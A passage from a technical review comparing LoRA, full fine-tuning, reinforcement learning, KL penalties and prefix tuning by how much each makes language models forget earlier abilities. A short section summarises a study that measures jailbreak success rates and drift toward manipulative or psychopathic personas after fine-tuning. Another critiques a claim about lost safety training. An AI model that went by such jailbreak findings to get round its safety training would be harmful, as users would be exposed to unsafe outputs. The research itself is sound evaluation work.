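| Mathematics, instruction tuning | LoRA | 4 epochs | 0.625 | 0.599 |
| | Full | 2 epochs | 0.641 | 0.599 |

In continued pretraining on code, LoRA's advantage over full fine-tuning in forgetting is 0.072 when both train on the same amount of data. It shrinks by about three-quarters, to 0.018, when both have the same HumanEval score, and LoRA needed five times as much data as full fine-tuning to reach that score.

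Instruction tuning on code is the strongest case for LoRA. At equal HumanEval scores, LoRA scores 0.185 higher on the untrained tasks, and the extra epochs of full fine-tuning don't explain all of that gap. After four epochs, the fully tuned model had dropped to 0.512 on the untrained tasks while scoring only 0.470 on HumanEval, so it had learned less than LoRA and forgotten more. However, whether two models match on HumanEval depends on how their answers are sampled. These scores come from sampling at a low temperature, which favours a model's most probable answers. At a higher temperature, the fully tuned model did better than rank-256 LoRA after the same four epochs, unless each model had at least 64 attempts at a problem.

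Full fine-tuning did slightly better in mathematics, scoring higher on GSM8K in both comparisons and forgetting no more than LoRA did. Biderman and colleagues conclude that LoRA can offer a better trade-off for code and full fine-tuning a better one for mathematics. They trained one model per condition, so the smaller differences in the table could be noise.

LoRA's advantage in retention also depends on when training stops. When the researchers trained on Tülu-v2-mix, a broad set of conversations, reasoning problems and code, full fine-tuning scored 0.660 after two epochs on tasks it had not been trained on, slightly above all three LoRA models. By the sixth epoch it had fallen to 0.621, while rank-16 LoRA scored 0.657. Full fine-tuning did most of its useful learning in the first two epochs, so an engineer who stopped there would have seen no retention benefit from LoRA.

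Other comparisons at matched performance disagree with one another. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base, a small older model that predicts missing words, on six classification tasks. LoRA's accuracy was mostly within a point or two of full fine-tuning's, but LoRA did less damage to the model's predictions on a sample of its pretraining text. This suggests that learning less isn't the only reason LoRA forgets less.

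*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) reports that LoRA forgot about as much as full fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Across the four question-answering datasets used for training, the model learned 549 questions and forgot 703 with full fine-tuning, and learned 551 and forgot 705 with LoRA. LoRA forgot slightly less on two datasets and slightly more on the other two. The adapters had rank 16 and covered only the attention matrices, but these tight limits on the update didn't reduce overall forgetting.

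Forgetting also occurs when a model learns several tasks in turn. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), the small language model BERT lost an average of 19.9 percentage points on earlier tasks under full fine-tuning and only 0.6 points under LoRA. Forgetting here means a fall from the score the model once reached on a task, so a model that never learned the task well has little to lose. Full fine-tuning still produced the more accurate model at the end, with an average accuracy of 64.5% compared with 59.5% for LoRA.

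A fair comparison must also tune both methods with equal care. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites 2022 research which found that earlier reports of equal performance often chose the best checkpoint using the same data on which they reported its score, and rarely tested for statistical significance. The 2026 paper's design gives both methods the same tuning effort, measures variation between random seeds, and sets in advance how small a difference must be for the methods to count as equal. Few studies of forgetting have met this standard.

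### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues offer an explanation of how LoRA causes forgetting, based on the structure of the weight matrices. They use singular value decomposition, which TinyLoRA also uses, to write each matrix as a sum of parts. Each part has an input direction and an output direction, called singular vectors, and a strength, called a singular value. Each part measures how far an input points along the input direction, multiplies that by the strength, and adds the result along the output direction.

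The researchers decomposed each weight matrix before and after tuning. They compared each of the ten strongest directions in the tuned matrix with every direction in the original, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They call a strong direction in the tuned matrix an intruder dimension if its similarity to every original direction is below a chosen threshold.

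The original directions together cover the whole space, so an intruder must be a mixture of them. It mixes a great many of them in small amounts. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a vector that mixes all the original directions equally has a cosine similarity of only 1/√4,096, or about 0.016, with each one.

For example, suppose a matrix's largest singular value is 10, and an adapter adds a component with a singular value of 50 in a random direction. The strongest direction in the tuned matrix will be close to the random one, and the original directions will each move down one place in the ranking. The researchers found this kind of shift in LoRA models, while full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the existing directions.

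The first training step shows one reason for the difference. Let G be the gradient, the matrix that shows how a small change to each weight would affect the error, and let η be the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. With simple gradient descent, the first changes to the weight matrix are:

full fine-tuning: ΔW = −ηG

LoRA: ΔW = −η(α/r)² G A₀ᵀA₀

A₀, the random matrix that A starts from, projects the gradient onto r random directions, so LoRA's first update differs from full fine-tuning's even on the same examples. Multiplying two trained matrices then tends to exaggerate the strongest directions. When Shuttleworth and colleagues gave A equal singular values, froze it and trained only B, the number of strong intruder dimensions fell sharply.

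"LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning: An Illusion of Equivalence" found intruder dimensions at LoRA ranks up to 256 in Llama-2-7B models trained by Biderman and colleagues. The fully tuned models had almost none among their ten strongest directions, and the same was true of a LoRA model of rank 2,048 trained on mathematics.

The number of intruders rose with forgetting. The rank correlation between the two was 0.971 across learning rates and stages of training on one RoBERTa task, and 0.59 for the Llama models. The number of intruders had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy on the trained task.

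To test whether intruders cause forgetting, the researchers weakened the strongest one in each matrix after training:

W′ = W + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

Here u and v are the intruder's output and input directions, and σ is its singular value. Setting λ to 1 leaves the model unchanged, and setting it to 0 removes the intruder. In a rank-256 Llama model trained on mathematics, a λ of 0.3 removed 33.3% of the forgetting and cut accuracy on the trained task by only 0.1%. In the rank-16 model trained on the same data, it removed 46.5% of the forgetting but cut accuracy by 15%. When the researchers instead weakened original directions of similar strength, forgetting increased, so the benefit didn't come from just shrinking the matrix.

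This is good evidence that intruder dimensions cause some of the forgetting in LoRA models. They don't explain why LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning, since fully tuned models have almost none. Shuttleworth and colleagues suggest choosing the model with fewer intruder dimensions when two perform equally well on the trained task. That advice makes sense for choosing between two LoRA models, but it could mislead someone choosing between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

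### When LoRA forgets more

Shuttleworth and colleagues also found settings that reduce or reverse LoRA's advantage. One is α, the constant that scales the update. They compared a fixed α of 8 with the common rule of setting α to twice the rank. Both gave equivalent accuracy on the trained tasks, but with α fixed at 8, models of every rank had intruder dimensions and forgot much more.

The learning rate also affects forgetting. In a series of rank-8 LoRA runs on one RoBERTa task, models trained at higher learning rates had more intruder dimensions and forgot more. At the highest rates, they forgot more than fully fine-tuned models did. All the LoRA models ended with similar task accuracy, so the extra forgetting could not be detected from that score alone.

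LoRA also did worse than full fine-tuning when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next task. The LoRA models lost earlier abilities faster, and those with the lowest ranks deteriorated most. Each task added its own intruder dimensions, which accumulated. This conflicts with the BERT experiment, in which LoRA forgot almost nothing. Differences in procedure may explain why, since Shuttleworth and colleagues also retrained the model's final classification layer before every test. They recommend keeping adapters separate when a model has to learn many tasks.

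The learning-rate result matters because LoRA needs a high learning rate to learn well. Thinking Machines trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in each condition. On small and medium-sized datasets for instruction following and reasoning, LoRA learned as fast as full fine-tuning and reached the same final performance if it had enough capacity for the data and was applied to all the layers. Its best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. The ratio was 9.8 in a fit to results from 14 models, and preliminary evidence suggested about 15 for very short runs. LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning with large batches, and raising the rank didn't help.

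These results show that LoRA can learn as much as full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines measured prediction error and reward on the new tasks but did not test what the models had lost, so we can't tell from these results whether LoRA still forgets less when it learns equally well. Shuttleworth and colleagues saw more forgetting at higher learning rates, so a learning rate ten times higher could make LoRA forget more. It doesn't necessarily move the weights ten times further, because the steps apply to A and B rather than to the full matrix.

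The finding also raises a doubt about part of the original evidence. Biderman and colleagues report searching for the best learning rate for each method, and in instruction tuning they too found that LoRA's was about ten times higher or more. But in the settings they list for continued pretraining, LoRA's rate is the same as full fine-tuning's on code and only four times as high on mathematics. LoRA may therefore have learned slowly and forgotten little in those runs partly because its learning rate was low. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Thinking Machines agrees that LoRA falls behind when a dataset is too large for the adapter.

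The trade-off between learning and forgetting also persists within the LoRA family when learning rates are carefully tuned. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compares LoRA with several related methods, with each method's learning rate chosen for performance on the new task. LoRA had the lowest average forgetting in 9 of 12 settings, but DoRA, a variant that trains the length and direction of the weight vectors separately, scored higher than LoRA on the new task in 10 of 14 comparisons.

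### Does a higher rank cause more forgetting?

If LoRA protects old abilities by limiting rank, forgetting should increase as the rank rises. Biderman and colleagues mostly found this pattern and describe rank as a way to choose between more learning and less forgetting. Later studies found a less clear relationship between rank and forgetting.

In *Donors and Recipients*, Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025) studied how training on one task in one language affects other tasks and languages. They used instruction-tuned models and training sets of at most 300 questions. To test the effect of rank, they trained three models on two tasks in three languages and measured what they call the harm rate, the proportion of cases in which the score on a different task fell by at least one percentage point.

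| Rank | Average change on other tasks (points) | Harm rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +0.34 | 3.5 |
| 16 | +0.50 | 5.1 |
| 32 | +0.68 | 7.6 |
| 64 | +0.82 | 11.8 |
| 128 | +0.67 | 18.5 |

The harm rate rose more than fivefold, although the average change stayed positive throughout. Higher ranks made the good results better and the bad results worse, so an average would have hidden most of the damage. A model can therefore improve overall while losing a particular skill that someone depends on.

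Some of the extra harm at higher ranks could come from larger updates rather than from the higher rank itself. LoRA's update is a sum of r pieces, where r is the rank, multiplied by α/r. Each piece acts in a single direction. Thinking Machines shows that all the pieces have the same expected size after the first training step. If α is fixed, the update is α times their average, so its expected size at that step doesn't depend on the rank. But Dymkiewicz and colleagues set α to twice the rank and kept the learning rate the same, which makes the update twice the sum of the pieces. The expected first step is then 16 times as large at rank 128 as at rank 8.

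Shuttleworth and colleagues avoided this problem in their RoBERTa experiments by lowering the learning rate as α rose, which kept the product of the two constant and controlled the size of the first steps. When the model learned six tasks in a row, it deteriorated most at the lowest ranks. This was a different kind of test on a much smaller model, so it doesn't overturn the other results, but it suggests that a low rank doesn't in itself protect against forgetting.

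Dymkiewicz and colleagues also ran a small comparison between rank-32 LoRA and full fine-tuning. On average, the two methods' effects differed by only 0.04 points. Both methods moved the score in the same direction for about 67% of the combinations of task and language. They used the same optimisation settings, which probably didn't suit them equally well.

Other rank sweeps show thresholds or mixed results. In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), the score on unfamiliar kinds of questions stayed at about 41.4 for ranks 16, 32 and 64, then fell to 38.9 at rank 128. The score on familiar kinds of questions also fell slightly. *How Much is Too Much?* (Rathore, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) varied the rank across several reasoning and recall datasets and found that LoRA could match or beat full fine-tuning, particularly on reasoning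 at certain ranks, and that forgetting depended on the task.

A higher rank doesn't always help a model learn. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) tested models on multi-step procedures in three areas, including travel and insurance. Full fine-tuning beat LoRA at every rank, and LoRA's score for completing travel tasks fell from 3.69 at the lowest rank to 3.10 at the highest, 128. The best possible rank-128 approximation of the full fine-tuning update would capture only 42.5% of the update's squared size. This doesn't prove that LoRA must fail on such tasks, since a different low-rank update might work just as well. Biderman and colleagues note about their own measurements that full fine-tuning may find high-rank solutions without needing them.

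Forgetting may depend more on how evenly an adapter uses its directions than on how many it has. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) adds a training penalty that discourages the update from concentrating in a few strong directions. In one set of runs, the penalty raised the update's effective rank, a measure of how widely it is spread, from 439 to 896. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was slightly lower with the penalty on the training data (1.78 instead of 1.83). It was also lower on two kinds of text outside the training domain (3.61 instead of 3.79, and 17.1 instead of 18.8), so the adapter forgot less without learning less. This fits the research on intruder dimensions, where the models that forgot more had updates dominated by a few strong new directions.

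### Can an arithmetic score show lost safety training?

Nair and Tao (2026) draw much stronger conclusions from the same kind of comparison. In *The Fine-Tuning Trap*, they tuned five small models, of 135 million to about two billion parameters, on 10,000 math word problems. They argue that full fine-tuning destroys safety training in small models, that LoRA preserves it, and that businesses in regulated industries must therefore use parameter-efficient methods.

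Nair and Tao's main evidence is Qwen2.5-0.5B's score on SVAMP, a test of simple arithmetic word problems with varied wording. The model scored 2.33% before tuning, 0.00% after full fine-tuning and 1.00% after LoRA. They interpret the 0.00% score as a collapse of the model's "safety alignment".

SVAMP can't support that conclusion. A typical question gives the number of chocolates in a packet, says how many are dark, and asks how many are milk. The benchmark contains no dangerous requests, so a model could fail every question and still refuse to help with a weapon. A lower score could mean that the model had become worse at arithmetic, at reading unfamiliar wording, or at giving answers in the form the scoring program expects.

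The result is weak evidence even about arithmetic, because the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning could easily be chance. The percentages are consistent with a test of 300 questions, of which the model would have answered seven correctly before tuning, none after full fine-tuning and three after LoRA. If two equally good models gave three correct answers between them, all three would come from the same model a quarter of the time.

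The score before tuning is also suspiciously low. The same model solved 35.63% of GSM8K problems, which usually take several steps, so it should have solved far more than 2.33% of SVAMP's simpler ones. After full fine-tuning, its GSM8K score rose to 38.59%. The most natural explanation is that the model's answers didn't match the format the scoring program required, even before tuning. Nair and Tao scored answers by exact match and describe no check for this problem. In their sample answers, the fully tuned model marks its result with three hash signs and the DoRA model uses four, so a program that looked for one marker could score them differently. The fully tuned model's sample answer is also wrong, because it adds the two numbers instead of subtracting. Formatting may therefore not explain every failure, but Nair and Tao don't rule it out as the main cause.

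The theory behind the claim also has problems. Nair and Tao say that full fine-tuning pushes models into intruder dimensions and that LoRA keeps them out, but Shuttleworth and colleagues measured the reverse. Nair and Tao also say that LoRA strictly limits how far the weights can move, to (α/r) times the sizes of A and B. But A and B can grow during training, which raises the limit.

The study has some evidence that full fine-tuning can harm very small models. SmolLM2-360M scored 11.5% before tuning on OrcaMath, the kind of problem it trained on. Full fine-tuning lowered this to 9.2%, while LoRA raised it to 14.8%. On the largest model, Gemma-2B, full fine-tuning gave the best results on all four tests, including SVAMP. The study used only one learning rate for each method, so the failures in the small models might reflect a poor setting. The researchers report no tests on harmful requests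 before and after tuning, so the study cannot show whether tuning damaged the models' safety training.

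## If not the number of parameters, what predicts the departure?

Forgetting is more closely related to how far a model's outputs move on the new task than to how far its weights move. How far the outputs move depends largely on where the training answers come from. A model that learns from answers it has just written usually stays closer to its starting point than one that imitates answers from elsewhere. The evidence for this is strong in small experiments but more mixed in language models.

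### Equal accuracy, unequal forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and calling software tools. They also trained OpenVLA 7B, a model that controls a simulated robot arm, to pick up a can. On each task they compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning trained the language models to imitate correct answers from other sources (DeepSeek R1 wrote the mathematics solutions, and GPT-4o wrote the chemistry ones). Reinforcement learning rewarded each correct answer the model generated, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

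To compare the methods at equal accuracy, the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and looked at the best trade-offs each method could reach between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. With reinforcement learning, scores on unrelated benchmarks barely changed as accuracy on the new task rose. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy but lost old abilities, most sharply when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses. Larger models did no better on the chemistry questions, where supervised models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all showed the same trade-off.

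These were almost certainly full fine-tuning runs. Shenfeld and colleagues never mention LoRA and don't state that every weight was trainable, but they report that all the methods produced full-rank weight updates, which LoRA can't produce at ordinary ranks. Both methods therefore trained the same number of parameters, so the difference in forgetting must have another cause.

### Predicting forgetting from outputs and from weights

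Testing possible predictors required far more training runs than the researchers could manage with language models, so they used a three-layer image classifier. They first trained it to recognise items of clothing and to label handwritten digits. A digit's label counted as correct if both were even or both were odd. They then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. Counting copies saved partway through training, they had about 500 networks per method.

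The table shows how well each measure of change predicted forgetting. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve accounts for.

| Change from the starting network | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, starting network first | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, tuned network first | 0.93 |
| Total variation between output distributions | 0.80 |
| Weights, counting those important to the old task more heavily | 0.58 |
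| Weights, largest stretch of any input (operator norm) | 0.58 |
| Straight-line distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Activations, straight-line distance | 0.55 |
| Activations, sum of absolute changes | 0.52 |
| Weights, sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |

KL divergence measured only on the new task predicted losses on the old one. Networks trained with supervised learning and with reinforcement learning fell on the same curve relating KL divergence to forgetting. The best measures of weight change predicted forgetting much less accurately, and some networks forgot a lot after their weights had moved only a little. Even the operator norm sets only an upper limit on how far the outputs can move.

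In the language models, the same kind of fit to KL divergence gave an R² of 0.71. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* quotes the 0.96 without saying that it comes from the image experiment, which makes the relationship look tighter than it was for language models.

Shenfeld and colleagues also considered the sparsity of the weight update (the share of weights that don't change) and its rank, two properties that matter for parameter-efficient tuning. They report no R² for either. Earlier research had found that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of the weights. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to bfloat16, a low-precision number format. Just above 1, for example, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.008 apart, so updates much smaller than that are lost to rounding. When the researchers repeated the training in a more precise format, the sparsity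 disappeared and performance was identical. Every method produced full-rank updates.

Rank therefore can't explain why reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning in these experiments. But none of the runs capped the rank, so we can't tell from them whether doing so would reduce forgetting.

### Why a model's own answers keep it close

Many tasks have several correct answers, and some ways of being correct are much closer to the starting model than others. Suppose the image classifier sees an 8. It gives each of the five even labels a probability of 0.16 and each odd label 0.04, so it is right 80% of the time. Two tuned networks could both be right every time:

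- The first gives each even label a probability of 0.2. Its KL divergence from the starting network is ln(0.2/0.16), or 0.22 nats.
- The second always answers 0. Its divergence is ln(1/0.16), or 1.83 nats.

(Both figures put the tuned network first. The other order gives infinity, because the tuned networks never choose odd labels and the starting network sometimes does.)

Reinforcement learning tends to produce the first network. The classifier samples labels from its own distribution, and the rewarded ones are spread evenly over the five even digits, so training raises the probability of all five together. Supervised labels can produce the second network. In one condition, the researchers labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, so the network had to abandon four acceptable answers without becoming more accurate.

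Shenfeld and colleagues prove a general version of this. If we sample from a distribution and keep only the correct answers, we get the always-correct distribution closest to the original. Under certain conditions, policy gradient training converges to the always-correct distribution closest to the starting model, among those the model can represent. Neural networks generally don't meet those conditions, so the proof explains the tendency but doesn't guarantee it. The proof also uses the divergence with the tuned model as its first argument, while the best predictor of forgetting has the starting model first.

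If forgetting depends on closeness to the starting model, supervised training with the right labels should do as well as reinforcement learning. An experiment tested this by calculating, for each digit image, the always-correct distribution closest to the starting model's, and drawing labels from it. Supervised training on these "oracle" labels forgot even less than reinforcement learning. This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning reduces forgetting only through the outputs it leads to. The oracle is hard to extend to open-ended text, where nobody can list all the correct answers.

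Reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning that the model trains on answers it has just written, and it usually also lowers the probability of wrong answers. A further experiment, on the chemistry questions, tested these two features separately. A simpler on-policy version that used only the model's correct answers retained old abilities about as well as GRPO. SimPO, which learns from fixed sets of right and wrong answers, led to about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning, so the benefit came from on-policy training rather than from lowering the probability of wrong answers.

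*Retaining by Doing* reaches the same conclusion with four instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, Llama-3.1-8B gained 60.4 points with GRPO, and its average score on other tasks did not fall. With supervised fine-tuning, it gained 25.5 points on Countdown and lost 36.4 on the other tasks.

In the same paper, some models forgot severely after training on correct answers that the starting model had written before training began. This complicates the explanation, because by Shenfeld and colleagues' proof those answers come from the always-correct distribution closest to the starting model. A likely reason is that each prompt had at most five such answers, and a model that trains on them repeatedly can memorise them instead of learning the distribution they came from. Little or no forgetting remained when the model being trained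 wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, which takes much less computation than generating new answers at every step.

On-policy training can also fail to protect old abilities. *Retaining by Doing* includes a simulation in which one cluster of outputs represents old knowledge and another the new task. Reinforcement learning left the old cluster largely intact when the new one was nearby, but the model began to forget when the new one was far away. For a similar model, *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that the reinforcement-learning objective reaches its optimum when the old cluster keeps its proper share of the probability.

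### Cases where a larger KL divergence didn't mean more forgetting

The correlation of 0.52 in *Retaining by Doing* seems to conflict with Shenfeld and colleagues' results. It pools 18 runs on three tasks, and KL divergence varies greatly between tasks. Llama-3.2-1B had a divergence of 70.6 after reinforcement learning on Countdown and forgot nothing, while Qwen-2.5-1.5B had a divergence of only 3.0 after supervised training on general-knowledge questions and lost 14 points elsewhere. When we calculate the correlation separately for each task from the published figures, it rises to 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for each of the other two.

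These higher correlations come from only six runs each, and they mostly reflect the gap between reinforcement learning, which had low divergence and little forgetting, and the other runs. Among supervised runs, KL divergence predicted forgetting poorly. The researchers trained each model on its own earlier answers and, separately, on answers from a larger model. In four of the six comparisons, the run with the larger divergence forgot less.

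The relationship was also unreliable in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, in which Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) taught instruction-tuned models new facts from documents. For two of the models, they tested whether divergence on the training material predicted losses in instruction following and mathematics. With invented news stories, the correlations were between 0.22 and 0.54. With biomedical articles, three of the four were negative. Each correlation rests on only a few training methods, so none is precise. Overall, KL divergence seems useful for telling a large departure from a small one, but it can't reliably rank two similar training runs.

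Padmanabhan and colleagues found that the more an ability had improved in post-training, the more it tended to decline when the models learned from new documents, with correlations of 0.83, 0.98, 0.94 and 0.56 in the four models. This fits the claim that tuning tends to move models back towards their pretrained behaviour. The correlations are probably somewhat inflated, because the gain and the loss are both calculated from the same post-training score, so any error in that score affects both.

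### Six training objectives with the same adapter

Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, tested how much the training objective matters when the size of the adapter is fixed. Every run used rank-16 LoRA with the same learning rate. They compared six objectives:

- ordinary supervised fine-tuning
- supervised fine-tuning with a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model
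- direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones
- odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which combines supervised training with a similar comparison
- conditional fine-tuning, which adds a safety label to each prompt
- inoculation prompting, which explicitly asks for bad behaviour in some training prompts, so that the model learns to connect that behaviour with the request

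One test measured "persona drift", the tendency to give answers typical of narcissism, psychopathy or Machiavellianism. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on mathematics problems, drift was small at first under every objective. After 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, drift was clear under supervised fine-tuning, DPO and inoculation prompting, with the largest increase under supervised fine-tuning. ORPO and the KL penalty produced no measurable drift. The adapters were the same size throughout, so the number of trained parameters can't account for these differences.

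The KL penalty did less well against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Averaged over all lengths of training on mathematics, attacks succeeded 11.5% of the time against the KL-penalised models, the highest rate for any objective, compared with 8.5% for supervised fine-tuning and 6.8% for ORPO. On the other three training sets, the differences were within the margin of error. Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that KL penalties substantially reduce vulnerability to attack, but these averages don't support that, and a model can become easier to jailbreak even while its score on a personality test stays stable.

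The comparison also doesn't fully isolate the effect of the objective. DPO and ORPO used unsafe answers as examples of what to reject, which amounts to extra safety training. That training may partly explain ORPO's resistance to jailbreaks.

### Capping rank or penalising KL

A KL penalty limits departure directly. In reinforcement learning, the objective becomes:

average reward − β × KL(tuned ‖ starting)

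The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. The starting model has a divergence of zero, so its score is its average reward. If a tuned model scores at least as well on the whole objective, its divergence is at most its gain in average reward divided by β. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the divergence is therefore at most 1/β.

*Retaining by Doing* used a β of 0.05, which allows up to 20 nats per response. In the digit example, moving to the nearest perfect answer took only 0.22 nats. The penalty's weakness may explain why removing it made little difference to forgetting, except when the Llama models trained on instruction following. The limit also applies only to the average over training prompts, so behaviour on other prompts can change a great deal.

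Capping the rank provides no comparable guarantee. In *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) derive an upper limit on KL divergence that rises with LoRA's rank but also depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the size of the gradients. The limit depends on rank through the factor (2√r + √d + √k)², where r is the rank and d and k are the dimensions of the weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, going from rank 1 to 64 raises this factor by only 23%, although the factor also appears in an exponent. The derivation covers a single-layer network and assumes that A and B both start with random values, whereas LoRA normally starts B at zero.

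Their experiments are more informative than the bound. In brief GRPO runs on models with one to three billion parameters, divergence did rise with rank, and LoRA kept its accuracy without a KL penalty. Dropping the penalty also saved time, because training no longer had to run the starting model for comparison. The researchers describe the results as exploratory.

LoRA can protect old abilities even when its rank is high. In *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), a study of robot-control models trained with reinforcement learning, forgetting was 0.6% with rank-512 LoRA and 40.9% with full fine-tuning. The average effective rank of the updates was similar (303 for LoRA and 325 for full fine-tuning), but full fine-tuning spread its changes much less evenly across the layers. Both methods used on-policy training, so that alone didn't prevent forgetting here.

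Padmanabhan and colleagues directly compared a rank cap with a KL penalty. The table averages their published results for four instruction-tuned models that learned from the invented news stories.

| Method | New facts | Following instructions | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 81.0 | 46.9 | 76.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.0 | 68.5 | 33.7 | 65.4 |
| Full fine-tuning with KL penalty | 35.5 | 70.6 | 37.5 | 71.3 |
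| LoRA, rank 16 | 35.4 | 78.3 | 45.1 | 75.3 |
| Full fine-tuning, learning rate chosen to limit forgetting | 35.3 | 78.0 | 45.1 | 76.8 |
| DiSC, learning rate chosen to limit forgetting | 42.2 | 77.5 | 44.5 | 74.2 |

Models learned as many new facts with LoRA as with the KL penalty, but LoRA preserved much more of their earlier ability. However, full fine-tuning did as well as LoRA once the researchers chose its learning rate to limit forgetting. (They chose it using the same benchmarks, which makes the last two rows look better than they should.) In the first comparison, LoRA used the same learning rate as full fine-tuning, although it usually needs one about ten times higher. Its advantage may therefore have come from a learning rate that was low for LoRA, not from its low rank. With the biomedical articles, the methods differed much less in how much earlier ability they preserved, and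 models trained with LoRA learned the least.

DiSC, the researchers' own method, did best overall. The starting model is given the first part of a document and predicts the next sentence. The model in training is trained to match those predictions without being given the first part, so it learns the document's contents from the starting model's output probabilities. DiSC's result supports the idea that the choice of training target matters at least as much as any restraint on the update.

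Engineers can also combine the two limits. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found severe forgetting in models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters trained with ordinary LoRA. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 reduced forgetting substantially, and the models learned the new task slightly better. A coefficient of 0.01 almost eliminated forgetting but slowed learning somewhat. The best results came from combining the penalty with replay, which mixes data resembling the model's earlier training data into the new training set.

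## How do prefixes, soft prompts and other small modules compare with LoRA?

No parameter-efficient method stays closest to the starting model in every comparison. In one study, large prefixes preserved general knowledge better than LoRA adapters of the same size. In another, soft prompts (the input vectors trained in prompt tuning) damaged safety and fairness more than LoRA did. The methods act on different parts of the model, and some of their differences follow from the mathematics of attention.

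### What a prefix can change in one attention layer

When a token draws information from other tokens, the attention layer gives each of them a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If token j has the score sⱼ, its weight is

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(s) over all the tokens. The layer's output t is the average of the tokens' value vectors, weighted by a. Now add one trained prefix position with score s₀ and value vector p. It adds exp(s₀) to the denominator, so it takes a weight of α = exp(s₀) / (exp(s₀) + Z) and shrinks all the other weights by the same factor:

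aⱼ′ = (1 − α)aⱼ

t′ = (1 − α)t + αp

Suppose three tokens have attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If a prefix takes a weight of 0.2, theirs fall to 0.4, 0.24 and 0.16. The ratio is still 5:3:2, and the prefix can't change it. It can still change the output a great deal, because its value vector can be any size. If the old output was (10, 0) and the prefix's value is (0, 10), the new output is (8, 2). If the value is (0, 1000), the new output is (8, 200).

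Petrov, Torr and Bibi conclude in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that a prefix only biases a layer's output towards a learned vector. A longer prefix supplies several vectors to mix, so the bias can point in more directions, up to one per position. But they found that the attention on each prefix position hardly varied with the input, so trained prefixes made little use of these extra directions.

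A prefix can't make a first-layer attention head swap its outputs, t₁ and t₂, at the final token of two inputs that end in the same token. Because that token is the same, the head mixes the prefix vectors in the same proportions for both inputs, and both outputs move towards the same point. t₁ can reach t₂'s original position only if t₂ started closer to that point, and t₂ can reach t₁'s only if t₁ started closer. Both can't be true, however long the prefix is. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves a related result for a single-layer transformer with fixed weights: under certain assumptions, prompt tuning can't fit some datasets of just two examples that share a token.

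### How IA3 and bottleneck adapters differ

IA3 trains far fewer numbers than a long prefix, but it can change relative attention within a layer. A token's attention score depends on how well its key matches the query, the vector for the token being updated. Suppose the query is (1, 1) and two tokens have keys (2, 0) and (0, 1). Multiplying matching entries and adding them gives scores of 2 and 1. If IA3 scales the keys by (0.4, 2), the scores become 0.8 and 2, so the second token now gets more attention. LoRA can do the same when it adapts the query or key matrices. IA3 is more restricted because it can only strengthen, weaken or reverse features that the frozen model already computes, so an entry of zero stays zero.

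Bottleneck adapters came earlier and look more like prefixes. An adapter of width m computes m numbers from its input, passes them through a nonlinear function and uses them to weight a sum of m trained vectors. A prefix with m positions also weights a sum of m trained vectors, using its attention scores. But attention weights can't add up to more than 1, so any weight on the prefix reduces the weight on the original tokens. A bottleneck adapter leaves the original signal at full strength and can add any amount to it. Although these adapters start near zero, nothing in their structure keeps the change small during training.

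### Selecting a skill and learning a new one

Petrov and colleagues tested the limits of prefixes on very small transformers. They trained a model with one layer and one attention head to sort ten digits into ascending order, with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but a one-vector prefix reached 0% on the same task. The model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix couldn't reverse that.

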